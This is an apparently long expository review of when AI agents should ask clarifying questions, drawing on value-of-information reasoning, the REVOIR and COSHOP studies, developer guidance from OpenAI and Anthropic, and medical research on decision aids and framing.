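2 × (1 − p) if the traveller can change it

The wrong purchase leaves someone who wanted flexibility 38 worse off if the ticket is fixed and 2 worse off if it is changeable, compared with the 8 they would have got from the right one. If asking leaves them 1 worse off, the agent should ask before buying the fixed ticket unless p is above about 0.974, but it should buy the changeable one without asking once p is above 0.5. A threshold of 90 per cent would be too low for the fixed ticket and far too high for the changeable one. A developer could set a different threshold for each decision according to the stakes, but working out those thresholds requires the same calculation as the value of information.

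Other systems choose questions by information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For a belief split 0.8 to 0.2, H is about 0.72 bits. A clear reply removes all of that uncertainty, so asking about the tickets has an information gain of 0.72 bits whether or not the traveller can change the cheap one. If the agent also has no idea whether the traveller prefers tea or coffee, asking about that would gain a full bit, the most any yes-or-no question can. An agent that ranked questions by information gain would therefore ask about the drink first, even though the answer wouldn't help it choose a ticket.

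Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, set the two approaches side by side. Under one rule, the agent asks when

I > λc

where I is the information gain, c is the cost of the question and λ converts that cost into the same units. Under the other, it asks when

R(now) − E[R(after the answer)] > λc

where R is the expected loss from the best decision the agent can make with what it knows. The second is the value of information expressed in losses. They prove that the rules coincide when the agent's final task is to state probabilities and its loss is logarithmic, meaning that the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. A weather forecaster scored in this way gains from every reduction in uncertainty. A ticket buyer gains only from reductions that could lead to a different ticket.

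Information gain is a natural choice when the only task is to identify something. Dutta and colleagues built a test of this kind, a version of Twenty Questions in which a model must find a hidden item among 25 to 300 candidates by asking about listed attributes. The model succeeds when the answers have ruled out all but one item. Even here, picking the most informative question each time doesn't guarantee the shortest game, so they computed the best possible sequence of questions for comparison. For agents that will act on the answer, their proposed procedure uses the expected loss whenever someone can specify it.

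### How REVOIR decides

The ticket example had two kinds of traveller, two tickets and a table of values. Real requests come in ordinary language, without such a table. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), a method that uses a language model to estimate what is missing.

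It builds on assistance games, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2016. An assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant, who share the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The assistant therefore does well only if it finds out what the person wants, or guesses correctly. In the version for conversations, the reward at each step is

R = G(s, θ) − C

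where θ is the user's intent, s is the state of the world and the conversation, and G is how well the final state serves that intent, which counts only when the conversation ends. C is the cost to the user of reading questions, writing answers or receiving the wrong action. If the assistant has a model of how users with each intent would behave, the game becomes a planning problem with one hidden quantity, θ. An exact solution is out of reach when requests, questions and answers can be any text at all, so REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

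One test request was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The user might mean the 1947 film (Edmund Gwenn), the 1994 remake (Richard Attenborough), or one of the television versions. REVOIR first has a language model propose five interpretations and score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. It then scales the scores to add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities.

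The model then drafts five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user who had each interpretation in mind, revises the probabilities in light of that reply, writes the answer it would then give and scores that answer. REVOIR averages these scores and subtracts the cost of the messages to get V_ask, the value of asking. To get V_act, the value of acting now, it scores the answer it would give immediately. If the user is able to object, it adds the expected value of a second attempt after a correction, minus the cost to the user of writing one. It asks its best question if V_ask is greater than V_act, and otherwise answers. After each reply from the user it repeats the process. (The paper applies the term "value of information" to the expected reward after an answer, before subtracting the reward from acting now. The comparison comes to the same thing.)

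Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also prove that, setting aside the burden of asking, an answer can't reduce the expected reward of an assistant that always picks the best action from a fixed set. The assistant can keep its original choice unless the answer points to a better one. The proof assumes that the assistant updates its beliefs correctly and that asking changes only what the assistant knows. Asking has no benefit if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the user replied. This is true of some consent conversations in hospitals, and would be true of an agent that asks for a preference after buying the ticket.

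REVOIR remains vulnerable to overconfidence. If none of the five interpretations is what the user meant, no simulated reply will reveal it. In the question-answering tests, it also estimated the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of its most likely interpretation. If it wrongly assigned that interpretation a probability of 98 per cent, it would estimate only a 2 per cent chance of a correction. And because it looks only one question ahead, it can undervalue a question that is useful only in combination with another.

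### Fewer questions in a simulated kitchen

The clearest results come from ADAPT, a test in which an assistant prepares meals in a text-based simulation of a home with over 230 objects. Each simulated user has hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first, and the assistant is scored on the share it satisfies. With no examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 51.5 per cent of preferences for one group of users and 49.5 per cent for another. It did about as well as an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

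When the model also had examples of other users' preferences, the scores rose to 58.8 and 56.0 per cent, about six points better than always asking. An assistant fine-tuned on this task to learn when to ask scored about 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

REVOIR beat the always-ask method only when it had those examples. Information about what people tend to want seems to have helped the model choose better questions or interpret the replies. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the rival methods' scores come from an earlier paper and REVOIR was handicapped by having to ask all its questions before starting to cook. Even the best version left more than 40 per cent of preferences unsatisfied.

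Results on ambiguous questions like the one about Santa are more mixed. A second language model scored each final answer from 0 to 1 against a reference answer for what the user had meant. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, first when the assistant's answer ended the conversation and then when the user could correct it. In ReAct, a common way of running agents, the model reasons in words before each step and decides for itself whether to ask. The figures for REVOIR and the information-gain method are for the same limits on message length.

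| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions plus corrections, when allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until uncertainty falls below a threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Information gain | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.544 | 3.1 | 0.562 |

The last four scores in each half of the table are fairly close. The methods differ more in how often they bothered the user, and REVOIR's advantage over ReAct appears only in the second half. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied on that and asked less, because a wrong answer does less harm when it is easy to correct, as with the changeable ticket. The other interactive methods asked more. The gap between REVOIR and ReAct was wider with larger models, where ReAct asked very little and its answers were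 less accurate.

When allowed to reason for longer, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often listed every plausible answer, such as the actor in each version of the film, instead of asking or guessing. This gave the model its best score, higher than any method that asked questions, though the scoring did not penalise length. Listing every answer works for a question about a film because the reader can skip the lines that don't apply, but an agent asked to buy tickets can't buy them for every option the user might have meant.

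### Corrections that never come

Relying on corrections works only if users notice mistakes. All the users in these experiments were language models, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the simulation for the film-type questions with nine people from a university. Each person read conversations along with a note of what the user had meant, and said whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. In six of the other 17, the person missed the error and would have accepted an answer that conflicted with the note they had just read.

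Asking is worth more when the person might not notice a mistake in time to correct it. Suppose the traveller with the changeable ticket has a one in ten chance of noticing too late. A mistaken purchase is then worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−30) = 2.4 on average instead of 6. Buying at once yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 8.48, and the value of the answer rises from 0.4 to 1.12. This is more than the 1 lost by asking, so the agent should now ask. Someone in Susan's position has almost no chance of correcting a mistake in time.

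The simulated users were also more patient than many real ones. In a further test, the simulated user brushed off one question in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess," and REVOIR still had the highest or nearly the highest scores. But an irritated person may stop using the assistant altogether, which this kind of simulation doesn't measure. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call trials with real users an important next step.

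### More reasoning, fewer questions

Reasoning for longer may not help a model recognise what it doesn't know. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to very high. Above the "low" level, the model asked very few questions. Its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends.

They infer from the models' behavior that the extra effort goes into composing a better answer and not into considering whether another question would help. The reasoning models they tested were small and inexpensive, but the explanation is plausible. A detailed reply to the wrong interpretation of a request looks thorough, so neither the model nor a hurried user may go back to the original request. Extra reasoning can improve both V_act and V_ask, but only if the model is comparing them.

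Training may also discourage models from asking. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks in tests where each request has one intended meaning, the model has little to gain from asking. The REVOIR experiments show that developers can't assume a model with stronger reasoning will be better than its predecessor at deciding when to ask, though they don't show whether training had this effect.

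### What developers tell their models

Developers also give their models written guidance about when to ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants the models behind ChatGPT to behave, has included rules for agents since September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rules on asking in the revisions of December 2025 and August 2026, although both included small edits that OpenAI did not itemise.

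For ordinary requests, OpenAI wants the assistant to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. The assistant therefore guesses what most people would want, which may be wrong for users with uncommon wishes. To limit the harm from wrong guesses, OpenAI has a different rule for agents: when the user's goals or values are unclear, the assistant should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. Expected harm depends on both the probability of an error and its size, so this rule is similar to weighing the value of information, but with an emphasis on harm that can't be undone.

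If the agent is still uncertain, it should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios. In the ticket example, that means buying the flexible ticket, which is worth 4 to one kind of traveller and 8 to the other. A cautious default like this prevents the worst mistakes, here a loss of 30, but it can still leave most people with something they didn't want. Four travellers in five would have preferred the cheap ticket, and each of them gets 4 instead of 10.

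OpenAI also requires the assistant and user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to check. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. The assistant replies with one message that lists the dates, the hotel area, a budget of $4,000, an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks whether this is right. One reply can settle several uncertainties at once, so each answer takes the user less effort. This approach works less well if the user approves the list without reading it.

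In another example, the user wants the assistant to delete old promotional emails and cancel unread newsletters. The assistant offers to archive the emails instead, and to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing. Like being able to change a ticket for a fee, archiving reduces the harm of a wrong guess, so the assistant has less need to ask about each message. An agent can often lower the value of information this way before deciding whether to interrupt the user.

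Agents must keep to the agreed scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's best interest. On a strict calculation this is inefficient, because the agent will sometimes stop to ask when its guess was right. But the rule doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of its own accuracy. Under the value-of-information rule, an agent that wrongly gives its guess a 0.98 chance of being right would skip the question, whereas a spending limit would still stop it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the intended balance, in which agents fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

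Anthropic puts more weight on explaining its reasons. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and is written mainly for the models themselves. The accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), stresses the value of explaining the company's intentions thoroughly. An agent that understands the harm that interruptions and mistakes cause may cope better with a situation that no rule foresaw. But the more the decision depends on the agent's judgment, the harder it is for users to predict when it will stop, and the more harm an overconfident judgment can do. A fixed limit on spending or deletion is a sensible addition to either approach.

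OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of the constitution. A tester could check whether an agent takes reversibility into account by giving it the same request and the same information about the traveller many times, with a cheap ticket that can't be changed in half the trials and a changeable one in the rest. If the agent asks equally often in both cases, it isn't taking reversibility into account.

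## Informing people before asking them

The value-of-information calculation treats a reply as evidence of what the person wants, but people can't report a wish they lack the facts to form. Take the traveller again, and the cheap ticket that nobody can change or refund. The agent asks, "Cheap or flexible?" Half of the travellers who would want flexibility don't realise that the cheap ticket is final, so they say "cheap". Everyone else answers accurately. An agent that buys whatever each traveller names will average

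0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) + 0.1 × 8 = 5.8

The agent would have averaged 4.8 by buying flexible tickets without asking, so the replies raise its average reward by only 1, and asking lowers it by the same amount. With well-informed travellers, the replies raised it by 4.8. If nobody knew the rule, everyone would say "cheap" and the agent would average 2, which is worse than if it hadn't asked. The proof that an answer can't reduce the expected reward doesn't apply to this agent, because it mistakes a misunderstanding of the fare rules for a settled preference. Adding "you can't change or refund the cheap one" to the question would solve the problem.

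### Preferences that form along the way

The traveller knew what they wanted but lacked one fact. In many decisions, people don't yet know what they want, and they form a preference as they learn about the options. Psychologists call this a constructed preference.

In 1991, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked whether people already have values that can answer any question an interviewer might ask. If they do, the interviewer's main duty is to avoid distorting the answer. On the opposite view, people have firm values only on basic or familiar matters and must work out the rest, so an interviewer who asks one neutral question and leaves may collect an answer that the person has barely thought about. James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne similarly argued in a 1998 review of consumer research that buyers often form their preferences as they choose, using methods that vary with the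 task. Someone choosing among forty hotels may first rule out those above a certain price, while the same person choosing among three may compare them on every point, and the two methods can lead to different hotels.

A bad question leads someone who already has a preference to misreport it. People without one form it partly in response to the question and the information around it, so there may be no single fact about what they wanted all along. Most medical decisions probably fall somewhere between these cases. Susan couldn't have had a preference about hormone therapy before she heard of it, but she dreaded surgery from the start.

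### Choices that changed with information

The best-known evidence that information changes choices comes from men with benign prostatic hyperplasia, a non-cancerous enlargement of the prostate that causes urinary trouble. Surgery can relieve the symptoms but often causes a form of sexual dysfunction. According to *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, 40 per cent fewer men prefer surgery once they know about the sexual risks.

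The figure comes from a pilot study by Wagner, Barrett and colleagues (1995), *The Effect of a Shared Decisionmaking Program on Rates of Surgery*. Two groups of urologists, serving two large American prepaid health plans, showed patients an interactive videodisc about surgery and "watchful waiting". The researchers examined the men's preferences and compared trends in surgery rates with those in regions of the same plans that did not use the disc. Those regions help to rule out causes that affected a whole plan, such as a new drug. But the researchers did not assign patients or regions at random, and urologists who agree to try such a programme may already be more willing than others to hold off on surgery. The disc also covered more than sexual side effects, so the study can't isolate the effect of telling patients about them.

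In their longer report, Mulley and colleagues call the study observational and mention two randomised trials in a footnote. One found the same 40 per cent drop, and the other, in the UK, found a rise in the proportion choosing surgery. Both were too small for their results to be statistically significant. The shorter article leaves the footnote out. Neither version gives a starting rate, so a 40 per cent fall could mean a drop from 50 men in 100 to 30, or from 5 to 3.

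A companion study offers better evidence that information helped than a fall in the surgery rate alone would, since a frightening film could also produce a fall. In *Patient reactions to a program designed to facilitate patient participation*, Barry, Fowler and colleagues (1995) examined which of the men who had seen the programme chose surgery. Men who rated their current symptoms negatively had seven times the odds of choosing it, and men who rated the prospect of sexual dysfunction negatively had one-fifth the odds. If half of the men untroubled by the sexual risk chose surgery, for example, odds one-fifth as high would mean that about one in six otherwise similar men who minded the risk did. The margins of error are wide (0.08 to 0.48 for the one-fifth), but the men's choices followed what they said they cared about.

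Later figures from Washington state are harder to interpret. Group Health's *Implementing decision aids affects care decisions in urology* (2015) reported that prostate surgery declined after the organisation introduced video decision aids. The underlying paper, *Decision aids for benign prostatic hyperplasia and prostate cancer*, compared patients before and after the change and found that the aids had reached only 22 per cent of the men who had recently taken drugs for an enlarged prostate. If the videos alone caused a sizeable fall across the whole group, they must have changed the decisions of a large share of the men who received them.

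In the heart study, which has a stronger design, researchers in Toronto randomly assigned patients with stable angina to receive a decision aid or not. Mulley and colleagues report that preference for bypass surgery or for opening the artery fell from 75 to 58 per cent. In a randomised trial, such figures compare two groups, so they don't mean that 17 in every 100 patients changed their minds after seeing the aid. The aid could also have moved some patients towards surgery, which the net difference wouldn't show.

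Mulley and colleagues explain the result by saying that most such patients wrongly believed that bypassing or opening a clogged artery would prevent a heart attack. This is plausible, but the COURAGE results came seven years after the Toronto trial, so the aid must have relied on weaker evidence. In a later American study, 88 per cent of patients still believed that the artery-opening procedure would lower their risk of a heart attack.

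Informing patients can make them more or less likely to choose surgery, depending on their condition. In a study of back pain that Mulley and colleagues cite, information reduced the share choosing an operation from 47 to 32 per cent among patients with a herniated disc, who tend to recover eventually without one. It raised the share from 29 to 39 per cent among those with spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal that tends not to get better by itself. Both changes were in the direction that the evidence supported. Pooling the two conditions would have shown a much smaller change.

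Better information sometimes has little effect on how many people choose each option. In the trial reported in *Efficacy of a Decision Aid in Breast Cancer Patients Considering Immediate Reconstruction*, 87.2 per cent of women given a decision aid were satisfied with their information about breast reconstruction, compared with 73.2 per cent of those given a leaflet. Yet the share who had reconstruction was similar, at 70.3 per cent with the aid and 72.3 per cent with the leaflet. The women may already have known enough to choose, or the aid may have led some to choose reconstruction and a similar number to decide against it.

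Mulley and colleagues chose their examples to make a case, and they disclosed interests in it. Mulley received royalties from a distributor of decision aids, and Elwyn had founded a group that produces free ones. Information alone may not explain some of the effects. In a British trial on abnormal uterine bleeding, for instance, the women who had less surgery had also been interviewed about their preferences.

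### Asked but not informed

Doctors can ask patients for a preference without giving them the information they need to form one. For *How Informed is the Decision about Breast Reconstruction after Mastectomy?* (Lee, Ubel and colleagues, 2016), 126 women at a cancer hospital in North Carolina completed a questionnaire before having a breast removed. Of these women, 90.4 per cent said that a clinician had asked for their preference about reconstruction.

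But the women scored an average of 58.5 per cent on nine factual questions. Only 14.3 per cent knew the risk of a major complication in the first two years after reconstruction (16 to 40 per cent, according to the questionnaire), and nearly all the others guessed too low. Women who had reconstruction knew no more about the risk than women who didn't. Only 40 per cent knew that women are equally satisfied with or without reconstruction.

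Surgeons may have given patients some of the wrong answers. Lee and colleagues note that other studies put the complication rate at 5 to 15 per cent, mostly because they stopped counting after about 30 days. A woman who correctly remembered a 30-day figure would have been marked wrong. Other women answered before seeing a plastic surgeon, who might have told them more, although those who answered afterwards did not score significantly higher. A surgeon may also reasonably skip the drawbacks of an operation that doesn't interest the patient.

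Even among women who had reconstruction, only 31.4 per cent recalled discussing its disadvantages at least to some extent, while 76.5 per cent recalled discussing its advantages. White patients were also more likely to report some discussion of disadvantages (63.2 per cent) than non-white patients (20.7 per cent).

*Quality of Patient Decisions About Breast Reconstruction After Mastectomy* (2017) also compares the same women's goals with their treatment. The researchers used each woman's ratings to calculate which option suited her better. By this calculation, mastectomy alone suited 82 women better, but 43 of them had reconstruction. Reconstruction suited 41 women better, and 36 of them had it. Only 52 of 120 women (43.3 per cent) met the standard for a high-quality decision, which required a knowledge score of at least 50 per cent and treatment that matched their goals.

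That standard is lenient on knowledge, since a woman could meet it without knowing the complication risk. It may be too strict on goals, because the calculation could miss a reason that mattered to her. (The first paper reports that 40 per cent of the women had immediate reconstruction, while the figures in the second imply about 64 per cent, perhaps because the second counted later operations.) Even with generous allowances for these problems, a record that a clinician asked these women what they wanted would be little evidence of the quality of their answers.

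### What a decision aid contains

A decision aid is meant to supply the missing knowledge before or during the conversation. It describes the decision, lists the options with their benefits and harms, and helps people work out what matters to them. Some are a single page, such as the option grids Elwyn helped develop, which compare treatments under the questions patients ask most often. Others are booklets, videos or websites that patients go through alone or with family, saving the doctor time.

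*Empowering patient choice* (Hollands, Gray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten aids for men with an enlarged prostate. Most covered drugs and surgery, and some included watchful waiting or lifestyle changes. The newer ones added less invasive procedures, which change so fast that an aid is soon out of date. Several were tailored to the reader, for example using his symptom score, prostate size or ranked preferences. But most concentrated on describing treatments, and Hollands and colleagues judged that the most effective aids also drew out the patient's values.

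The aids presented risk in different ways, including verbal descriptions, charts and natural frequencies, which are counts out of a stated number of people. They did not always present the risks of each option equally. A verbal description such as "complications are fairly common" leaves a woman to guess how common. Using the figures from the North Carolina questionnaire, an aid could instead tell her that of 100 women who have reconstruction, between 16 and 40 will have a major complication within two years and between 60 and 84 will not.

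Absolute numbers matter for the same reason. The Toronto result is a fall of "more than 20 per cent" relative to the starting figure, or 17 percentage points in absolute terms. Both are correct, but readers can tell how many people are involved only from the second. An AI agent comparing two insurance policies could mislead in the same way by saying that one halves the risk of an unpaid claim when the risk falls from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

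### Steering by wording, order and omission

In 1982 Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky showed that wording alone can change which treatment people choose. They asked patients with chronic conditions, doctors and graduate students to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many of every 100 patients survive. With surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiation, the numbers are 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same results as deaths, which were 10, 32 and 66 with surgery and 0, 23 and 78 with radiation.

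Eighteen per cent of those who read about survival chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read about deaths. Readers seem to give the danger of the operation more weight when they see 10 deaths set against none than when they see 90 survivors set against 100. The doctors were as susceptible as the patients, despite their training.

Both descriptions are true and complete, so a rule against lying would permit either. Roughly a quarter of such people would choose differently depending on which description they read, and the writer can influence their choice without their noticing. The choice was hypothetical, though, and a real patient would have more time and could ask questions. The simplest precaution is to give both versions. If someone's choice changes between them, their preference is not yet firm enough for a doctor or an agent to act on.

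Order can have a similar effect. A person who screens forty hotels by price won't see what the expensive ones offer, so whoever puts price first has partly determined the choice. Language models that stand in for users may be affected by order too, and researchers who use them often shuffle the options to prevent a bias towards one position.

Omission is probably the easiest method to use unintentionally. The surgeons in North Carolina may just have enjoyed describing what reconstruction can achieve. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* warns that doctors naturally tend to imagine that the right treatment is the one they specialise in, or the one their hospital performs most. Leaving things out because of enthusiasm would have the same effect as deliberately trying to sell the operation.

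Some decision aids openly encourage certain choices. *A randomized trial of an intervention to improve use and adherence* describes Heart to Heart, a website that calculated patients' risk of heart disease, explained the benefits and harms of treatments and helped them clarify their values. It also encouraged them to lower their risk in a way they could accept and keep up. Few people would object to a nudge towards giving up smoking, but mixing information with encouragement would be troubling in a preference-sensitive decision, where a patient couldn't tell which was which. A company that earns commission on one product has a motive to build a shopping agent that mixes the two.

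### Agents that have to teach

Tests of AI agents have mostly assumed that users know what they want and will say so if asked. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that this assumption is unrealistic, citing Fischhoff and Bettman. In their example, a first-time buyer of hiking boots can state a size and a budget, but can't answer a question about lug depth (the height of the tread on the sole) without learning that it affects which ground is safe to walk on.

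They propose a model of such users called COPREF, for co-constructed preferences. Let F be all the features a user might care about, and let S_t be the features on which the user has formed a preference by turn t of the conversation. Earlier tests in effect set

S_t = F for every t

so that a question about anything gets a correct reply. In COPREF, S_t starts small and grows only when the agent mentions a feature in a suitable way. What counts as suitable depends on a distinction that economists drew in the 1970s between three kinds of product feature.

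| Kind of feature | Example | What the user needs | What lets the user form a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Price, size | Only to be asked | A question, an example or an explanation |
| Experience | Sequins on a dress | To see real options | An example |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Background knowledge | An explanation |

The model comes from economics and consumer research, but medicine has similar cases. A patient can say without help whether a daily tablet would be a nuisance. Life on a ventilator is harder to judge from a description. Mulley and colleagues cite a study in which a short video led more patients with advanced cancer to prefer not to be put on a ventilator. When a choice depends on the chance of complications, the patient needs an explanation.

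To check the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for examples or an explanation at least once, and 44 per cent asked for both. People stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent of the time after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of which features need explaining.

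The study shows that people want different kinds of help, but it is weaker evidence that each kind of feature needs its own remedy. Participants received the help they had asked for, so the study can't establish whether an explanation would have worked as well as examples. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, however casual, and treated "I don't care" as a settled preference when it came first. But a hiker who has never had a blister might say that about boot width. The participants were also mostly young people recruited by word of mouth.

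### Good at searching, poor at informing

COSHOP, the benchmark built on this model, tests whether agents can help such users shop for clothes, films and books. Each of the three catalogues has 100 simulated users, based on real customers' records. A language model plays the user and is given only the preferences the user has formed so far. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent searches the catalogue and writes a report recommending five items, and the user picks one. The pair succeeds if the user picks the target, the last item the real customer bought or rated highly.

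Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time when it received the user's full preferences at the start, but 27.6 per cent of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. The drop comes partly from having to ask at all and partly from features that users need examples or explanations to judge. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0 per cent when questions alone could reveal every preference, but 27.7 per cent when some features needed that extra help.

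The table shows how many of the user's relevant preferences had formed by the end of the conversation, and how often the user then picked the target.

| Model | Clothes: preferences formed | Clothes: success | Films: preferences formed | Films: success | Books: preferences formed | Books: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54% | 42% | 40% | 46% | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 37% | 24% | 35% | 25% | 11% |
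| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 56% | 28% | 21% | 24% | 6% |

GPT-4.1 mini, the smallest and oldest of the three, did best on films and books. It used all five turns, whereas GPT-5.2 ended 37 per cent of its conversations after two and focused on searching. One in five of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already made clear, such as whether a film really had to be a thriller. None of the five models tested explained technical features, although their instructions summarised the theory. Newer models may do better, but better searching alone wouldn't be enough.

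Poor information also makes it harder for users to judge the agent's work at the end. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target in its five recommendations 65 per cent of the time, but users picked it only 56 per cent of the time. Some reports left out or misstated features, and some users hadn't learned enough to tell the candidates apart. When the researchers gave users complete descriptions and full preferences, the users chose from the five more accurately than any agent had ranked them.

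More information during the conversation helped too. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with full catalogue entries, its average success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. However, the simulated users read every line of an entry, which real users may not do. Giving two models the user's past ratings, which an agent might have used to guess instead of asking, lowered success in all three catalogues.

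### What the simulated shoppers leave out

The benchmark sorts features by a statistical rule that sometimes gives odd results. A feature counted as search if the customer chose it much more often than its share of the catalogue would predict, as experience if the customer chose it at about the expected rate, and as credence if it was rare or the customer tended to avoid it. By this rule the author's name was a credence feature for all 100 book buyers, although readers can have a favourite novelist without needing a technical explanation. Some of the gap between 94.3 and 27.6 per cent may therefore reflect the rule and not the agent's failure to teach. The program that read the agents' messages also identified their questions correctly only 74 per cent of the time, so agents may have missed credit for some good questions.

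Saracay and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications in the model. A simulated user needs only one suitable message to form a preference, and that preference never changes or fades. Real people may look at examples, realise they need an explanation, and later change their minds. Both assumptions make the simulated users easier to help, which makes the low scores more striking.

A third simplification matters more for the theory of constructed preferences. In COPREF, the user's preferred value for each feature is whatever value the target item has. If the target is a wool sweater, the user will prefer wool once material comes up in the right way. The agent's messages affect when the user discovers a preference but can't change what it is. Even if the agent described wool in a way that would put off half of real shoppers, the simulated user would still want it. A slanted report could, however,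 lead the user to pick the wrong item, and the benchmark would count that as a failure.

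## Ways of asking what matters

People who understand their options may still not know which one suits them, and some who do know don't manage to say so in a short appointment. Many decision aids both explain the treatments and ask about values, so a trial of the whole aid can't show how much the questions contributed. A British trial on heavy menstrual bleeding tested the two parts separately.

### A nurse with a set of cards

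*Effects of decision aids for menorrhagia on treatment choices, health outcomes* (Kennedy, Sculpher and Coulter, 2002) reports on 894 women with heavy menstrual bleeding (menorrhagia) whose doctors had referred them to six hospitals in south-west England. No treatment is clearly best. Hysterectomy, the removal of the womb, ends the bleeding for good but is major surgery. Drugs avoid the risks of surgery, but they often have side effects and a woman may have to take them for years.

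The researchers randomly assigned the women to three groups. The first received usual care. The second received a booklet and a video at home six weeks before seeing a gynaecologist. The third received the same booklet and video, and also had a structured interview with a research nurse just before the appointment. The table gives the results after about two years.

| Group | Had a hysterectomy | Mean cost per woman |
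|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 48% | $2,751 |
| Information | 48% | $2,026 |
| Information and interview | 38% | $1,566 |

Neither the pack nor the interview consistently affected health, so the interview seems to have spared some women an operation without leaving the group in worse health.

*A multicentre randomised controlled trial assessing the costs and benefits* (Kennedy, Sculpher and colleagues, 2003) includes the whole interview, which took 20 minutes on average. The nurse asked each woman about earlier treatment and what she hoped to get from the appointment, such as reassurance or a choice of treatments. The woman then said how far she agreed with five statements about who should decide, including "I don't want to decide, I want the hospital doctor to decide".

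The woman then used two sets of cards. Nine cards described effects on the body, such as periods stopping for good, and seven described effects on daily life, such as a short hospital stay or being able to get pregnant later. She picked and ranked the three that mattered most from each set, then chose an overall top three from those six. The nurse waited until near the end to ask whether she wanted a particular treatment. The nurse wrote the answers on a summary form, which the woman could give to the gynaecologist or keep to herself.

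Some cards described outcomes, such as "I do not want a scar," and others named treatments, such as "I want my womb removed." A woman who picks a treatment card tells the nurse what she wants done but not why.

### What the interview changed

The hysterectomy percentages count only women who had some treatment. Among all the women who reported on their treatment, the figures are 39, 42 and 32 per cent, so the interview group still had the lowest rate. After adjusting for differences between the women, the researchers estimated that the odds of hysterectomy in the interview group were 0.60 times those under usual care, but the size of the effect is uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.38 to 0.96.

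The saving is less certain because a few women had very high costs, many of them unrelated to bleeding, which strongly affected the averages. When Kennedy and colleagues left out inpatient stays and unrelated care, the interview group cost only £35 less per woman than usual care and £94 less than information alone. Still, the interview cost only about £4 in nurse's time.

Information alone helped women form preferences. Among those who had no preferred treatment at the start, 28 per cent had one after the consultation under usual care, compared with 50 per cent of those who received the pack and 54 per cent of those who were also interviewed. Among women who stated a preference after the consultation, 46 per cent of the usual-care group wanted a hysterectomy, compared with 32 per cent of the information group and 31 per cent of the interview group. Yet the information group had as many hysterectomies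 as the usual-care group.

The summary form may explain this. Women in both groups had read the booklet, but only the interviewed women had a written list of priorities to hand to the doctor. The trial can't separate the effect of thinking through the cards from the effect of giving the doctor the results.

It also provides little evidence that interviewed women were more likely to get what they wanted. Among women who had stated a preference and later had treatment, about half in every group got a treatment they had wanted, and between 17 and 21 per cent got one they had said they did not want. Right after the consultation, 15 per cent of interviewed women disagreed that their own opinion had been important in the decision, compared with 8 per cent under usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but a woman who has just ranked her priorities can also more easily notice when a doctor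 ignores them. Two years later, the interviewed women rated both their chances to take part in decisions and the results of treatment higher than the usual-care group did.

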